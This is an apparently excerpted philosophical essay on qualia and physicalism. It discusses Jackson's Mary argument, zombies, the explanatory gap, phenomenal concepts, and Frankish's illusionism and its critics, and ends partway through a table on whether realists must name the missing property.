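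Jackson answers by supposing that Mary once heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds. After seeing the tomato, she thinks she knows more about what other people experience, but then she remembers the lecture and worries that she is generalising from a single case. Her abilities stay the same throughout, so she seems to be worrying about a fact. Lewis could say that she is wondering whether other people's states are like her own, and that her neuroscience already answers that question. Jackson admits that he can't prove she learns a fact.

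Fine shades of colour are a more serious problem for the ability hypothesis. While Mary looks at the red-17 rose, she knows what it is like to see that exact shade, but like anyone else she can't reliably recognise it later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that she also can't imagine precisely that shade afterwards. She therefore has the knowledge without the abilities that Lewis lists.

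A defender might suggest an ability that Mary has only while she is looking, such as picking out a matching sample held beside the rose. But anyone with normal colour vision can match samples of any shade side by side. Mary could have had this general ability before she turned to the rose, when she didn't yet know what red-17 was like.

### Jackson's change of mind

Jackson himself came to reject the knowledge argument in the late 1990s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*. His main reason was that Mary's new knowledge has a purely physical cause. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he proposes as a rough rule that we shouldn't hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. By that rule, Mary shouldn't conclude that she has learnt about anything nonphysical.

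In 1982 Frank Jackson held that qualia have no physical effects, but argued that we could still have evidence for them, just as a report in one newspaper can be evidence that another paper carries a similar report, though neither caused the other. He later decided that this comparison did not help, because we can infer one report from the other only if we know that they have a common cause, and we know this only because of the way newspaper reports in general affect us.

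Jackson also tried to explain why Mary seems to learn something nonphysical. We normally find out about a thing's intrinsic properties quickly and about its relations to other things slowly. We can usually see at a glance that something is round, but to find out whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the time of year, we have to collect information and compare it. Jackson thinks colour experience is an exception, because it gives us complicated relational and functional information at a glance. We therefore mistake this information for information about an intrinsic quality, and because the information obviously isn't about an intrinsic physical quality, we take the quality to be nonphysical.

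Jackson's explanation depends on the representationalist theory behind it. Mary already knew everything about what experiences of red represent, so Jackson has to say that she could in principle have deduced how red looks. He accepts this, but no one has shown how the deduction would go. His rule about causes is more widely useful, though it counts only against the dualist's account of what Mary learns. A physicalist can accept the rule and still hold that Mary learns something, namely a new way to think about a physical property.

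### Zombies

Jackson preferred his argument to the zombie argument because some people sincerely deny that zombies are possible. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, states the zombie argument in terms of P, the complete physical truth about the universe, and Q, any truth about felt character, such as that someone is in pain.

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
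2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

A zombie matches a conscious person neuron for neuron, so the argument counts against identifying felt character with neural states as well as with functional ones. Chalmers explains the third premise with an image from Kripke. If God could have created everything physical in our world without creating any experience, he had more work to do to make people conscious.

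The second premise is that whatever is conceivable is possible. Here something is conceivable if reasoning alone can't rule it out. Water seems to be a counterexample, since we can conceive that it isn't H2O, but Kripke held that this is impossible.

Chalmers replies that when we conceive of water that isn't H2O, we are conceiving of a possible world but misdescribing it. Suppose the seas contain a different substance, XYZ, that looks, tastes and behaves like water. If our world turned out to be like that, we would conclude that water was XYZ. Since water is in fact H2O, we should describe the imagined world as having no water, only a substitute for it.

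A physicalist can't easily say that we misdescribe the zombie world in the same way, because whatever feels like pain is pain, whereas something can seem like water without being water. Chalmers allows one exception, which is that words such as "mass" and "charge" could refer to hidden intrinsic natures, and the world we imagine could have the structure of ours without those natures. Experience would then depend on the natures, as Russellian monists think. He therefore concludes that either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

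A physicalist can still reply that what holds for water doesn't hold for experience, and that no possible world matches the zombies we conceive of. She then needs a connection between brain and experience that Chalmers calls a "strong necessity", and he thinks her only reason to believe in it is to save her theory. To answer him, she needs to explain why experience should be an exception.

### The explanatory gap

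Levine drew a weaker conclusion from the same sort of intuition. *Materialism and Qualia* compares the claim that pain is C-fibre firing with the claim that heat is the motion of molecules. The reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. Before we knew what heat was, our notion of it consisted entirely of its causal role, so explaining how molecular motion plays that role explains everything about heat.
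2. Our notion of pain includes how pain feels as well as its causal role.
3. The firing of C-fibres explains how something plays the role but not why it feels the way it does.
4. So identifying pain with C-fibre firing leaves something unexplained.

The same reasoning applies to functional states. We can ask why the state that plays the pain role feels like pain, whereas nobody who understands the physics asks why molecular motion behaves like heat.

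Levine says explicitly that the explanatory gap does not show that materialism is false. To reach that conclusion, one has to add, as Chalmers does, that whatever lacks a physical explanation isn't physical. But, as Nagel pointed out, an identity claim can be true even if we don't understand how it could be.

Levine is willing to treat the strength of gravity, which physicists cannot derive from more basic laws, as a brute fact with no explanation. But experience seems to occur only in highly organised systems, and he finds it odd that such systems should involve brute facts. Papineau (2010), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, argues that the connection between mind and brain seems mysterious only because we can't stop thinking about them in a dualist way.

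The gap also means that a physicalist could be certain that pain is identical to some physical state and have no way of finding out which. Suppose we meet aliens like Lewis's Martian, who have hydraulic D-valves in place of C-fibres. Pain might be the firing of C-fibres alone, or it might be either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of D-valves. Everything we know about human pain fits both hypotheses. Functionalists face a similar question about how closely another creature's functional organisation must resemble ours for it to feel what we feel.

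### Structure and change

Future scientists might seem likely to find the missing explanation. Chalmers argues that no new physical theory could provide it:

1. Physical descriptions tell us only about structure and dynamics, that is, how things are arranged and how the arrangement changes.
2. From truths about structure and dynamics, one can deduce only more truths about structure and dynamics.
3. Truths about experience are not truths about structure and dynamics.
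4. So one can't deduce truths about experience from a physical description.

In support of the first premise, he points out that physicists describe particles and fields by their positions in space and time and by properties such as mass and charge. They define these properties by their possible values and their effects. Relativity and quantum mechanics introduced only new structures and new laws for how those structures change. As for the second premise, facts about molecules can entail surprising facts about living things, such as that a cell will divide, but these too are facts about how things are arranged and what they do.

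Chalmers argues that we can't deduce experience from physics by way of representation, because "represent" has two meanings. In one sense, representing red means responding to red things and acting appropriately. A physical description can entail that someone does this, but it leaves open whether she experiences anything. In the other sense, representing red means having an experience of red, and we can't deduce from physics that anyone does that. A representationalist such as Tye can accept that the deduction fails but maintain that both meanings pick out the same property, and that we discover this a posteriori.

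Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers have found a technical problem with the argument. Chalmers counts truths about space as structural, but elsewhere he defines spatial terms by the role space plays in causing spatial experiences, so some structural truths would entail truths about experience. Roelofs argues in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space* that a small change to the premise avoids this problem.

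Clark, Lyre and Dennett would deny the third premise. Chalmers supports it mainly by arguing that Mary could know all about structure and dynamics without knowing what it is like to see red. The argument therefore gives people unconvinced by Mary's story little new reason to change their minds. It is useful because it explains why further lectures in physics would not teach her what seeing red is like. Like Levine's argument, it needs another premise to get from a failed deduction to the conclusion that experience is nonphysical.

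### Concepts made of experiences

The comparison with water doesn't help physicalists as much as they once hoped. Chalmers thinks a perfect reasoner who knew P could deduce that water is H2O by working out what fills the lakes and falls as rain. Block and Robert Stalnaker dispute this, but many physicalists accept that experience is a special case. They try to explain why by appealing to phenomenal concepts, which we apply to our own experiences by having or recalling them. Brian Loar proposed the idea in 1990, and philosophers now call it the phenomenal concept strategy.

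Balog holds in *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (2012) that phenomenal concepts are partly made of the experiences they refer to. On this view, when you attend to a headache and think "this feeling", the thought is about the headache because the headache is part of it. Papineau compares such a concept to quotation marks, which we use to refer to a word by displaying it. But being made of something isn't enough for a concept to refer to it. Balog points out in *Illusionism's discontent* that our concept of an atom is realised in atoms, but that is not why it refers to them.

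We can also think about pain without feeling any, as when we tell a dentist that nothing hurts. Balog calls the concepts we use in such cases indirect and thinks they depend on the direct ones. She uses the direct concepts to explain why felt character seems to escape physical description, and her account suggests a similar explanation of Mary's case:

- Mary can't form the direct concept of seeing red in her room, because she has no experience of red to make it from. When she leaves, she acquires a new concept of a property she already knew about under a physical description.
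- Zombies are conceivable because a direct concept doesn't pick out pain by a description such as "the state that injuries cause". No amount of reasoning from P will therefore uncover a contradiction in the idea of a zombie.
- There is an explanatory gap because someone who thinks of a headache in this way grasps what it is like by having it. Information about neurons plays no part in that grasp.

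This doesn't prove that experiences are physical, and Chalmers, who thinks they are not, has proposed a similar account of phenomenal concepts. Balog only needs to show that the account is compatible with physicalism. The arguments against physicalism depend on the premise that if we can't deduce facts about experience from physical facts, or explain them in physical terms, then experiences are not physical. Balog says that this premise, if true, is true a priori, so she can refute it by describing, without contradiction, a purely physical world whose inhabitants would be just as puzzled as we are.

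### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, argues that no version of the phenomenal concept strategy can work. He asks whether we can conceive of zombies who lack concepts with whatever special feature the physicalist proposes.

1. If we can, then the physical facts do not explain why C is true of us.
2. If we can't, then C is true of zombies too, and so it doesn't explain what we know about experience, because zombies don't know it.
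3. So either the physical facts don't explain C, or C doesn't explain what we know.

To support the second premise, he imagines Mary's zombie twin leaving her own black-and-white room. Zombie Mary can then sort red things by sight and think "I am in this state now". But there is nothing it is like for her to see the tomato, so she doesn't seem to make a discovery comparable to Mary's.

Balog suggested that when zombies talk about their "consciousness", they refer to states of their brains, so what they say may be true. Chalmers imagines two zombies arguing about whether they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond their functioning, and he thinks the one who denies it is right.

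Balog replies to the dilemma by accepting a second gap. We can deduce a physical description of our phenomenal concepts from P, but it doesn't explain Mary's discovery. A description in terms of how experiences feel explains her discovery, but we can't deduce it from P. Balog thinks both describe the same fact. In her view, the fact that we can't deduce one from the other is no more evidence of two facts here than it was in the original case of pain and the brain.

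Chalmers objects that the strategy then adds nothing to the physicalist's case. It doesn't give her a reason to reject the step from a gap in our knowledge to a gap in the world, and if she already has one, she doesn't need the strategy. This seems too harsh, because Balog's account still describes how a physical creature might come to be puzzled about its experiences. But the account persuades only someone who already allows that the two descriptions might be of one fact. Balog herself regards the result as a standoff in which neither side has to give up its position.

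Frankish (2016), an illusionist, argues in *Not Disillusioned* that the strategy at best explains why we think felt qualities could be nonphysical, and doesn't help us understand how they could be physical. Suppose we had a concept of Balog's kind for a belief, so that the belief was part of our thought about it. We might be unable to deduce facts about the belief, thought of in this way, from facts about neurons, yet have no difficulty accepting that the belief was physical. Since we do have difficulty accepting that pain is physical, the way the concept is built can't be the whole explanation.

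Balog could reply that a pain, unlike a belief, brings its feel into a thought about it. But then the feel explains the difference, and Frankish wanted to know how a feel could be physical. He adds that on Balog's view, experiences have felt character even when nobody is thinking about them. If we are acquainted with that character without thinking about it, he says, we can't blame our concepts for its puzzling features. This point is weaker, since a dog can have a toothache without being puzzled about how the pain relates to its brain.

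Balog also distinguishes having a state from analysing it into its components. You learn what a pain is like by having it, but she thinks you don't learn whether it is physical. This is a good answer to anyone who claims to tell by introspection that pain can't be a brain process, but it doesn't explain how a brain process could hurt.

### If dualism does not follow

Even if the physicalist is right and the step to a nonphysical property always fails, a realist can still say that the descriptions leave something out, because nobody could learn from them how red looks. This doesn't commit her to an extra property. Similarly, a biography of the Roman orator Cicero, who is also known as "Tully", may omit nothing about the man if it calls him only "Cicero", even though its readers can't tell from it that Tully was an orator.

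The arguments also give good reason to doubt that any identification is true by definition. If "seeing red" simply meant being in a state with a certain causal role, Mary should have been able to work out what it is like from what she knew about that role. A functionalist can insist that she could have, which is hard to believe, or that she gains only an ability when she first sees red, which has trouble accounting for red-17. An a posteriori identification survives this objection, but its proponent still has to say why we should believe it rather than its rivals. Levine's example of the D-valves suggests that correlations between experiences and brain states won't be enough to decide between them.

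## The demand that realists say what is left out

If a realist says that every description of the brain leaves out how red looks, an opponent can ask her what is being left out. If she answers "how red looks," she only repeats the phrase. She can't list causes, contents or reactions either, since she has just said that these leave it out. Dennett raised this difficulty for everyone who believes in qualia, and Frankish later made it more precise and directed it at those who are also physicalists.

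### Four features and a burden of proof

The word "quine" comes from Dennett's joke dictionary of philosophers' names, where it means to deny resolutely that something real or significant exists or matters. In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett set out to do this to qualia. He accepted that conscious experience is real and has properties, but denied that any of them are special in the ways philosophers had supposed. Traditionally, he said, qualia have four features:

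- They are ineffable, because nobody can tell another person exactly how something looks or tastes to her.
- They are intrinsic, which seems to imply that they are simple and have no parts to analyse.
- They are private, because no test can compare one person's qualia with another's.
- They are directly apprehensible, meaning that the person who has them is immediately aware of them.

To illustrate privacy, Dennett imagines a cable that feeds your visual experience into my brain. I report a yellow sky and red grass, which suggests that our qualia differ. Then a technician turns the plug upside down, and I report a blue sky and green grass. To decide which orientation is right, we would have to adjust the plug until my reports matched yours. But our reports already matched before we had the cable, and that could not show whether our qualia were the same.

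Many people who believe in qualia would reject this list and say they mean something more modest. Dennett wanted to make them prove it, and proposed treating their concept as "guilty until proven innocent". He compared it to *élan vital*, the supposed life force, which no biologist today could assume to be an innocent notion. One could use the term as a name for DNA, but that would be foolish, given the suspicion it now deserves. Block had answered the question of what qualia are, only half in jest, by borrowing Louis Armstrong's retort about jazz, that people who need a definition will never understand it. Dennett hoped that this answer would one day seem as quaint as laughing at someone who doubted that living things have *élan vital*.

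The comparison doesn't by itself shift the burden of proof, because a realist can answer it as Chalmers answered the comparison between the hard problem and vitalism. Dennett has to support the suspicion with other arguments, such as his story of Chase and Sanborn.

Dennett shows how hard it is to state a modest notion of qualia. Shoemaker had defined qualia as the "qualitative or phenomenal features" that make sense experiences resemble and differ from one another qualitatively, and he contrasted these features with what experiences represent. Dennett points out that some of his visual states also resemble one another in making him think about going to bed. He can notice this resemblance by introspection, and it isn't a matter of what the states represent. Anyone who denies that it is a phenomenal feature needs to say what "phenomenal" means.

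Shoemaker's functional definition of similarity provides an answer, since making someone sleepy doesn't lead her to believe that the objects she perceives are alike. But a realist who thinks functional definitions leave out the feel can't use it.

### Classic, diet and zero qualia

Physicalists often agree with Dennett that nothing has all four features, and then say that experiences obviously have a feel all the same. From 2007 onwards, Frankish questioned whether they are entitled to this second claim. Frankish (2012), in *Quining diet qualia*, asked whether there is any neutral way of saying what a theory of consciousness has to explain. He distinguished three notions, with names borrowed from soft drinks:

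- **Classic qualia** are introspectable qualitative properties of experience that are intrinsic, ineffable and subjective. ("Classic" here means full strength, and he sometimes says "private" where he here says "subjective".)
- **Diet qualia** are the subjective feel of experience, or what it is like, whether or not this feel is intrinsic, ineffable or private.
- **Zero qualia** are the properties of an experience that dispose the person who has it to judge that it has classic qualia, and to make particular judgements about what those qualia are like.

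Suppose Anna burns her tongue. If her pain has a classic quale, it has a simple quality that only she can know and can't put into words. Its zero qualia are whatever features of it dispose her to judge that it has such a quality. These could be features of her neurons. A creature built differently could have the same disposition for a different reason, just as glass and china are both fragile for different reasons. If her pain has a diet quale, it hurts, but believers in diet qualia leave open what the hurting consists in.

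Most physicalist realists believe in diet qualia. Tye, for example, holds that the feel of Anna's pain is a matter of what the pain represents, so he does not regard the feel as intrinsic in Frankish's sense.

### Frankish's dilemma

Frankish argues that the notion of diet qualia has no content of its own. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Imagine an experience that has zero qualia and nothing more. The person who has it is ready to make all the usual judgements about a private, indescribable feel.
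2. A believer in diet qualia will say that there might be nothing it is like to have this experience. Diet qualia must therefore add something to zero qualia, namely a subjective feel.
3. If this feel is intrinsic, ineffable and private, it is a classic quale.
4. She may answer that the feel only seems to have those features. If its seeming to have them is just its disposing us to judge that it has them, then it is a zero quale.
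5. If the seeming involves something beyond a disposition to judge, she has to say what. Frankish can't see what it could be, other than what is distinctive of classic qualia.
6. So diet qualia turn out to be either classic qualia or zero qualia.

This is a challenge, not a proof, because Frankish has not shown that his two options are the only ones. Physicalists have proposed that felt character is a poised content, a neural state or a position in a quality space. None of these is an ineffable, private quality, and none is by definition a disposition to make judgements about classic qualia.

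In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish argues that proposals of this kind aren't enough. He says a physicalist realist needs a concept of the phenomenal that is stronger than that of a "quasi-phenomenal" property, his later name for a zero quale, but weak enough to allow a physical explanation. Suppose she says that the feel of pain is a poised content representing damage. Frankish can agree that pains have such contents but ask why anyone should call them feels. If her only reason is that they make us judge that we have feels, he will say that she has explained an illusion. Similarly, it would be misleading to call psychic powers real if spoon-benders could only create the illusion of them.

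A realist might try to separate feels from judgements by considering a mistake. Suppose a drug confuses frightened people's judgement so that they insist they are seeing vivid red. Most of us would say that they are wrong about their experience, and that someone who looks at a tomato and says the same thing is right. The feel of red could then be whatever normally causes the judgement and is missing in the drugged people. Frankish has allowed that we may want to distinguish normal causes from deviant ones, but he would not call the normal cause a feel unless it were a classic quale.

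Frankish and the physicalist realist now agree that something physical normally causes our judgement that we have qualia, but disagree about whether that cause counts as a feel. Frankish can't settle this by definition. In 2016 he defined quasi-phenomenal properties as non-phenomenal properties that introspection misrepresents as phenomenal, but a physicalist realist will deny that the normal cause fits this definition. His 2012 definition of zero qualia is more neutral, because it allows a property to be a feel and also dispose us to judge that we have classic qualia.

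Some philosophers suspect that the disagreement here is small. Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, holds that every plausible and coherent physicalist theory must treat part of how consciousness seems as an illusion. He notes that on some theories this part is so large that weak and strong illusionism differ only in wording.

### Feels that nobody notices

Dropping one of the traditional features can make it harder to say what remains. In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish discusses an example that Dennett takes from experiments on change blindness. An image repeatedly changes colour, with a brief interruption between presentations, and people can look at it for some time without noticing. Dennett asks realists what they would say about their own colour qualia before they noticed the change.

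- If they say that their qualia were changing all along, they have to admit that their qualia might often change without their knowing.
- If they say that their qualia stayed the same until they noticed, qualia seem to be products of judgement, which is what illusionists think.
- If they say that they don't know, it is unclear what could ever settle the question.

A physicalist can give the first answer with little difficulty. If the feel of a colour is a neural state, it can change while a person's judgements about it stay the same, and science might discover when it does. This commits her to a difference between feels and judgements about them. But it doesn't explain to Frankish what a feel is, because he accepts that neural states change unnoticed.

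### The dualist's answer

A dualist can easily answer that an experience with only zero qualia would lack a real quality, distinct from every physical property and every disposition. For her, the experience in Frankish's first step is the pain of a zombie, which wrongly judges that it has qualia. She needn't accept the whole traditional list. She could hold, for instance, that the quality is nonphysical but that people can learn to describe it.

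The realist then faces the problems of dualism. She has to explain how the quality fits into a world where physical events seem to have physical causes. If she follows the early Jackson in saying that qualia have no physical effects, then Anna's qualia play no part in making her say that her tongue hurts. The more of the traditional features of qualia the realist accepts, the more directly Dennett's objections apply to her.

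A physicalist can't give the dualist's answer, because she thinks any physical duplicate of Anna would feel what Anna feels. She can say that a system unlike us, such as the one in Block's China-body case, might have the dispositions without the feel. But then she has to say which physical difference matters and why it determines whether the system feels anything.

In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, Tartaglia agrees with Frankish that no position between physicalist illusionism and the rejection of physicalism is tenable. Unusually, he rejects physicalism but still thinks phenomenal consciousness is an illusion. So a philosopher who gives up diet qualia doesn't have to choose between dualism and Frankish's physicalism.

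### Defining consciousness by example

In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, Schwitzgebel took up Frankish's challenge and looked for a definition that avoids dubious claims but doesn't reduce consciousness to something obviously functional. He thought the usual ways of defining a word would fail. We can't break the concept of phenomenal consciousness into simpler ones, as we can break "rectangle" into "right-angled" and "quadrilateral". Philosophers disagree too much about what consciousness does to define it by its causal role. Synonyms such as "qualia" would need defining too.

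Schwitzgebel's solution is to give examples of both kinds and let the reader see what the positive ones have in common:

| Phenomenally conscious | Not phenomenally conscious |
|---|---|
| The colours you see when you press on your closed eyes | The growth of your fingernails |
| An image of the Eiffel Tower that you call up at will | Your intestines' absorption of fats |
| Sudden fear after a near-accident on the road | Your readiness, before anyone asks, to say that six times four is twenty-four |
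| Dread of a monster in a dream | Your visual system's response to a display masked after a few milliseconds |

He says phenomenal consciousness is the most obvious feature, in terms of everyday psychology, that the positive examples share and the negative ones lack. We could teach someone the word "pink" in the same way, by showing her pink shirts and cherry blossom as positive examples and some orange and pale blue things as negative ones. She wouldn't need a theory of colour first, and it would be odd for her to ask whether pink things must be less than six miles wide.

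Schwitzgebel's definition assumes that one obvious concept fits the examples and that this concept picks out something real. The definition would fail if the positive examples had nothing important in common. It does not require experiences to be simple, ineffable, intrinsic, private or nonphysical, and Schwitzgebel's best guess is that none of these properties belongs to all experiences.

Schwitzgebel adds a "wonderfulness condition", which requires the definition to leave us able to wonder, at least for a moment, how consciousness is related to functions and brain processes. For example, someone can wonder where the curve y = x² − 2x + 2 crosses the x axis until she rewrites the equation as y = (x − 1)² + 1 and sees that it never does, because y is never less than 1. Similarly, someone could wonder whether pain is a brain process until an argument convinced her that it must be.

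He thinks zero qualia fail this condition. He wonders whether snails are conscious, although they presumably don't judge that they have private, ineffable qualities. If being conscious meant having zero qualia, there would be nothing to wonder about. This is a good reason to think the two concepts differ, but they could still pick out the same property, just as the concepts of water and H2O differ but pick out the same substance.

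### Frankish accepts the definition

Frankish adopted Schwitzgebel's definition. He agreed that it picks out an important kind of mental state and gives both sides a neutral description of what they are trying to explain. He also agreed that the positive examples may share a feature, which in his view is having introspectable properties that dispose us to judge that the states are phenomenal. Since an illusionist can accept everything in the definition, Frankish concluded that Schwitzgebel had not supplied the concept Frankish had asked for.

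At least one illusionist work uses a definition of this kind. A report for Open Philanthropy on which beings might matter morally assumes that illusionism is true, but it defines phenomenal consciousness by example, with as much "metaphysical innocence" as its author could manage.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz thinks the use of examples supports realism. If we learn words like "phenomenal" by pointing to cases, he argues, and those cases share a physical property, then the words refer to that property and realism is true. Frankish replies that a word learned from examples can also acquire descriptive content. People learn to use "phenomenal" while thinking about zombies, inverted spectra and colours that exist only in the mind, a practice he calls the "phenomenality language game". If this practice gives the word a meaning that no physical property fits, then using it for a physical property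 is misleading.

So the disagreement may be about what it takes for the term "phenomenal consciousness" to apply. Suppose scientists showed that the positive examples all shared a certain functional property. Schwitzgebel and Frankish would agree about everything in the brain, but Schwitzgebel could say that phenomenal consciousness is real and functional, while Frankish would say that the functional property is real and that phenomenal consciousness is an illusion.

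### Definitions that an illusionist can deny

Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, asked whether illusionists and realists disagree about more than words. He was struck by how little the two sides engage with each other. Nida-Rümelin, for example, holds that an illusionist doesn't really deny that phenomenal consciousness exists and is only "under the illusion of denying it". Niikawa looked for a definition of phenomenal consciousness on which illusionists could reasonably doubt that it exists and realists would deny that the doubt was reasonable.

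Niikawa starts from Stoljar's analysis, on which a state is phenomenally conscious if being in it essentially involves feeling some way. A headache meets this condition, but the natural loss of a hair doesn't, because nobody feels it. He thinks illusionists accept that headaches feel some way in this ordinary sense. He then adds the ingredients of Frankish's language game to the definition one at a time.

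| What the definition adds to "there is some way it feels" | Can we reasonably doubt that anything fits it? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| The feeling is what we attend to inwardly when we name it | No |
| The feeling includes colours, tastes and smells as we experience them | No |
| The feeling seems different from physical and functional properties | No |
| The feeling is different from physical and functional properties | Yes, because physicalism may be true |
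| The feeling is ineffable, intrinsic or private | Yes, and many realists do |
| If it appears to someone that she feels something, then she does | Only if the definition also includes one of the two doubtful additions |

Illusionists deny that seeming to have phenomenal consciousness is enough for having it, which makes the last definition look promising. But Niikawa argues that they have no reason to deny this if "feels something" has only its ordinary meaning. They need to deny it only when the definition also says that the feeling is nonphysical, ineffable, intrinsic or private. He concludes that the dispute is about terminology, namely whether being distinct from physical and functional properties is part of what "phenomenal consciousness" means.

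He does not think this makes the dispute trivial. An illusionist can say that philosophers popularized the term by talking about zombies and Mary, and that without those associations we could just say "consciousness". A realist can say that the standard definition is the ordinary idea of what an experience is like.

His argument depends on the first row of the table, where he takes both sides to accept the same claim. Frankish does say that people in pain have properties that people without pain lack. But he also distinguishes a functional sense of "what it is like", in which an experience is like something if we have a certain kind of information about it, from a phenomenal sense. In his reply to Balog, he says he doesn't think our present notion is the functional one. He and a realist may therefore agree that a headache feels some way without agreeing about what that means. If the ordinary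 notion of feeling already implies more than a functional property, the disagreement starts in the first row, before Niikawa adds anything.

### Innocent words and a loaded concept

Kammerer (2025), in *Defining consciousness and denying its existence*, defends a view of this kind. He describes two dangers for illusionists. If they define phenomenal consciousness as something nonphysical, it is easy to deny, but realists will complain that they never believed in such a thing. If illusionists define it innocently, without that commitment, denying it looks absurd. Kammerer advises them to accept the innocent definition. He argues that the concept people acquire from it is "explicitly innocent but implicitly loaded", and that this concept is what realists mean.

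An analogy shows how that could happen. Suppose a villager in the seventeenth century explains the word "witch" by pointing to some of her neighbours and not to others. Her definition is innocent because she doesn't mention magic, but her listeners still take the word to mean someone with magical powers. If all the women she pointed to turned out to be poor widows, nobody would conclude that witches were real and that a witch was just a poor widow.

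People have kept using other words after similar discoveries. When they learnt that whales were mammals and not fish, they didn't conclude that there were no whales. Niikawa's distinction between two kinds of property explains why whales differ from witches. Magical powers were part of what "witch" meant, whereas being a fish was something people believed about whales. Kammerer needs to show that the troublesome features of consciousness are part of the concept of consciousness, as magic is part of the concept of a witch.

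People's reactions to physicalist theories provide some evidence for this. Even those who accept that pain is a brain process find it hard to see how it could be, whereas nobody finds it hard to see how whales could be mammals. Frankish reports that Tartaglia thinks the concept of the phenomenal presents its object as having a subjective nature that no physical property could have. Schwitzgebel, by contrast, expects experience to turn out to be physical and sees no contradiction in that. If a neuroscientist convinced Anna that her pain was a brain process, she would probably say she now knew what pain was, not that she had never been in pain. Kammerer could reply that this is a fact about the everyday word "pain", which has plenty of functional content, not about the concept of how pain feels.

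Kammerer also warns illusionists against redefining phenomenal consciousness as something physical so that they can call themselves weak realists. Dennett made a similar point about calling DNA *élan vital*. The warning is sound if the concept of phenomenal consciousness has the built-in commitments Kammerer thinks it has. If it doesn't, a physicalist who says that the feel of pain is a brain process keeps the old meaning and reports a discovery.

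### Qualia quietism

The argument so far assumes that "phenomenal" has enough meaning for one side to assert that something is phenomenal and the other to deny it. Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, doubts this. Philosophers explain "phenomenal" by "qualitative", "qualitative" by "feely", and all of these by "what it's like". He thinks an outsider learns almost nothing from this circle. "Qualitative" can't mean "having to do with qualities", because every property is a quality. Pop stars sing about what it's like to fall in love, but they show little sign of attributing a peculiar kind of property to their mental states.

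Some realists try to escape the circle by asking people to look inward. *Why Qualia Aren't Like Unicorns*, a defence of phenomenal realism, asks readers to set aside all theories about qualia and substitute the word "quality" if "qualia" seems to imply too much. Mandik would not find "quality" any more informative. He accepts that a realist can at least point inward and say she means properties like *that*, since she thinks there is something there to point to. But different realists may be pointing to different things, or to nothing. He borrows Wittgenstein's image of people who each have a box nobody else can look into, and who all call what is in their own box a "beetle".

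Frankish can't even point inward in this way, because he thinks nothing there is phenomenal. Mandik therefore asks him to say what the supposed illusion is an illusion of. This is different from asking how a mental representation gets its content. Someone can say that a representation is about cows and not horses without having a theory of how it came to be about cows. Frankish sometimes describes phenomenal properties as magical or anomalous, which is more informative. But when Mandik sees something green, his experience doesn't seem to him to break any laws of nature, and he doubts that experience seems that way to anyone who hasn't studied philosophy.

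He calls his position "qualia quietism", the view that terms like "qualia" and "phenomenal properties" have so little content that neither affirming nor denying that such things exist is informative. He doesn't object to research on consciousness that uses the word in a clear functional sense.

Frankish answers that the language game gives "phenomenal" a meaning, even if not a fully coherent one. Many people outside philosophy know some of the game's moves, and children invent some of them, so the idea is not just a philosophers' mistake. He also thinks quietism is poor therapy, and compares Mandik to a comedian's psychiatrist character whose only advice to a patient is "Stop it!" Frankish thinks people inclined to believe in qualia need to know why the belief is so tempting.

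Mandik's doubt also affects zero qualia, because Frankish defines them by the judgement that an experience has classic qualia. If few people ever make that judgement, few experiences may seem to have zero qualia. Frankish can reply that the definition requires only a disposition to make the judgement, and that it may take a conversation about zombies to trigger it. But he still has to say what people would be judging. The definition of classic qualia includes the word "qualitative", which, unlike "intrinsic", "ineffable" and "private", has no meaning outside Mandik's circle.

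### Which demands the replies meet

Someone who asks what is left out may only want to know what the realist means. Schwitzgebel's examples explain this about as well as anyone could explain what "pink" or "furniture" means. Mandik's beetles are a reason for caution, since people might each have something different in mind. But the negative examples rule out many misunderstandings, and people sort new cases in much the same way, which would be surprising if they did not share a concept. Frankish's willingness to use the definition also suggests that it succeeds.

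Frankish wanted a claim about feels that a physicalist realist can accept and an illusionist can't. Examples don't provide one, because both sides accept the same list. Niikawa's additions don't provide one either, because illusionists can accept the ones he regards as beyond doubt, and a physicalist has to reject the claim that feels differ from every physical property.

A physicalist might accept only one of the traditional features of qualia. Block, for example, could say that Tye's theory leaves out an intrinsic, non-representational property of the experience. That is a definite answer, though Tye disagrees with it. It is less effective against Frankish, who has no reason to deny that brain states have intrinsic properties. He denies that any of these properties is qualitative, so Block would have to say what "qualitative" adds to "intrinsic".

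We can also read the demand as a request to describe the feel in terms that don't presuppose it. A physicalist who thinks pain is a certain neural state can do this by naming the state. But on that view, a complete neural description doesn't leave out any property, just as a biography of Cicero doesn't leave out Tully. It leaves out only a way of knowing how the property feels.

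## Whether a realist needs to name the missing property

Some realists deny that felt character is any functional, representational or dispositional property, but cannot say what it is instead. Robert Merrihew Adams (1995), in *Qualia*, quotes David Lewis's remark that philosophers "never say enough to introduce the concept" of qualia to someone who lacks it. Lewis still believed in qualia of a kind. Critics conclude from this inability to explain the concept that realists have no right to say that anything is missing.

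### The argument and its last step

Let F be any property that someone proposes to identify with the felt character of pain, such as being in a state that plays the pain role. The critics' argument runs as follows:

1. To deny that the felt character of pain is F is to claim that there is a difference between them.
2. The realist cannot state the difference without using "feel" or a word that means the same.
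3. So she has no grounds for her denial.

The second premise fairly describes many realists, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Being unable to state a difference is one of four easily confused inabilities with very different consequences.

| What someone might be unable to do | A comparison from outside the philosophy of mind | What the inability costs her |
|---|---|---|
| Define the property in other terms | Membership of a set | Nothing |
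| State how it differs from F | Telling identical twins apart | Nothing, if she has other evidence that they differ |
| Recognise any instance of it | The life force, *élan vital* | Her word may refer to nothing |
| Give any evidence that it differs from F | Denying that water is H2O because one can't see how it could be | She should stop denying that it is F, though she need not accept that it is |

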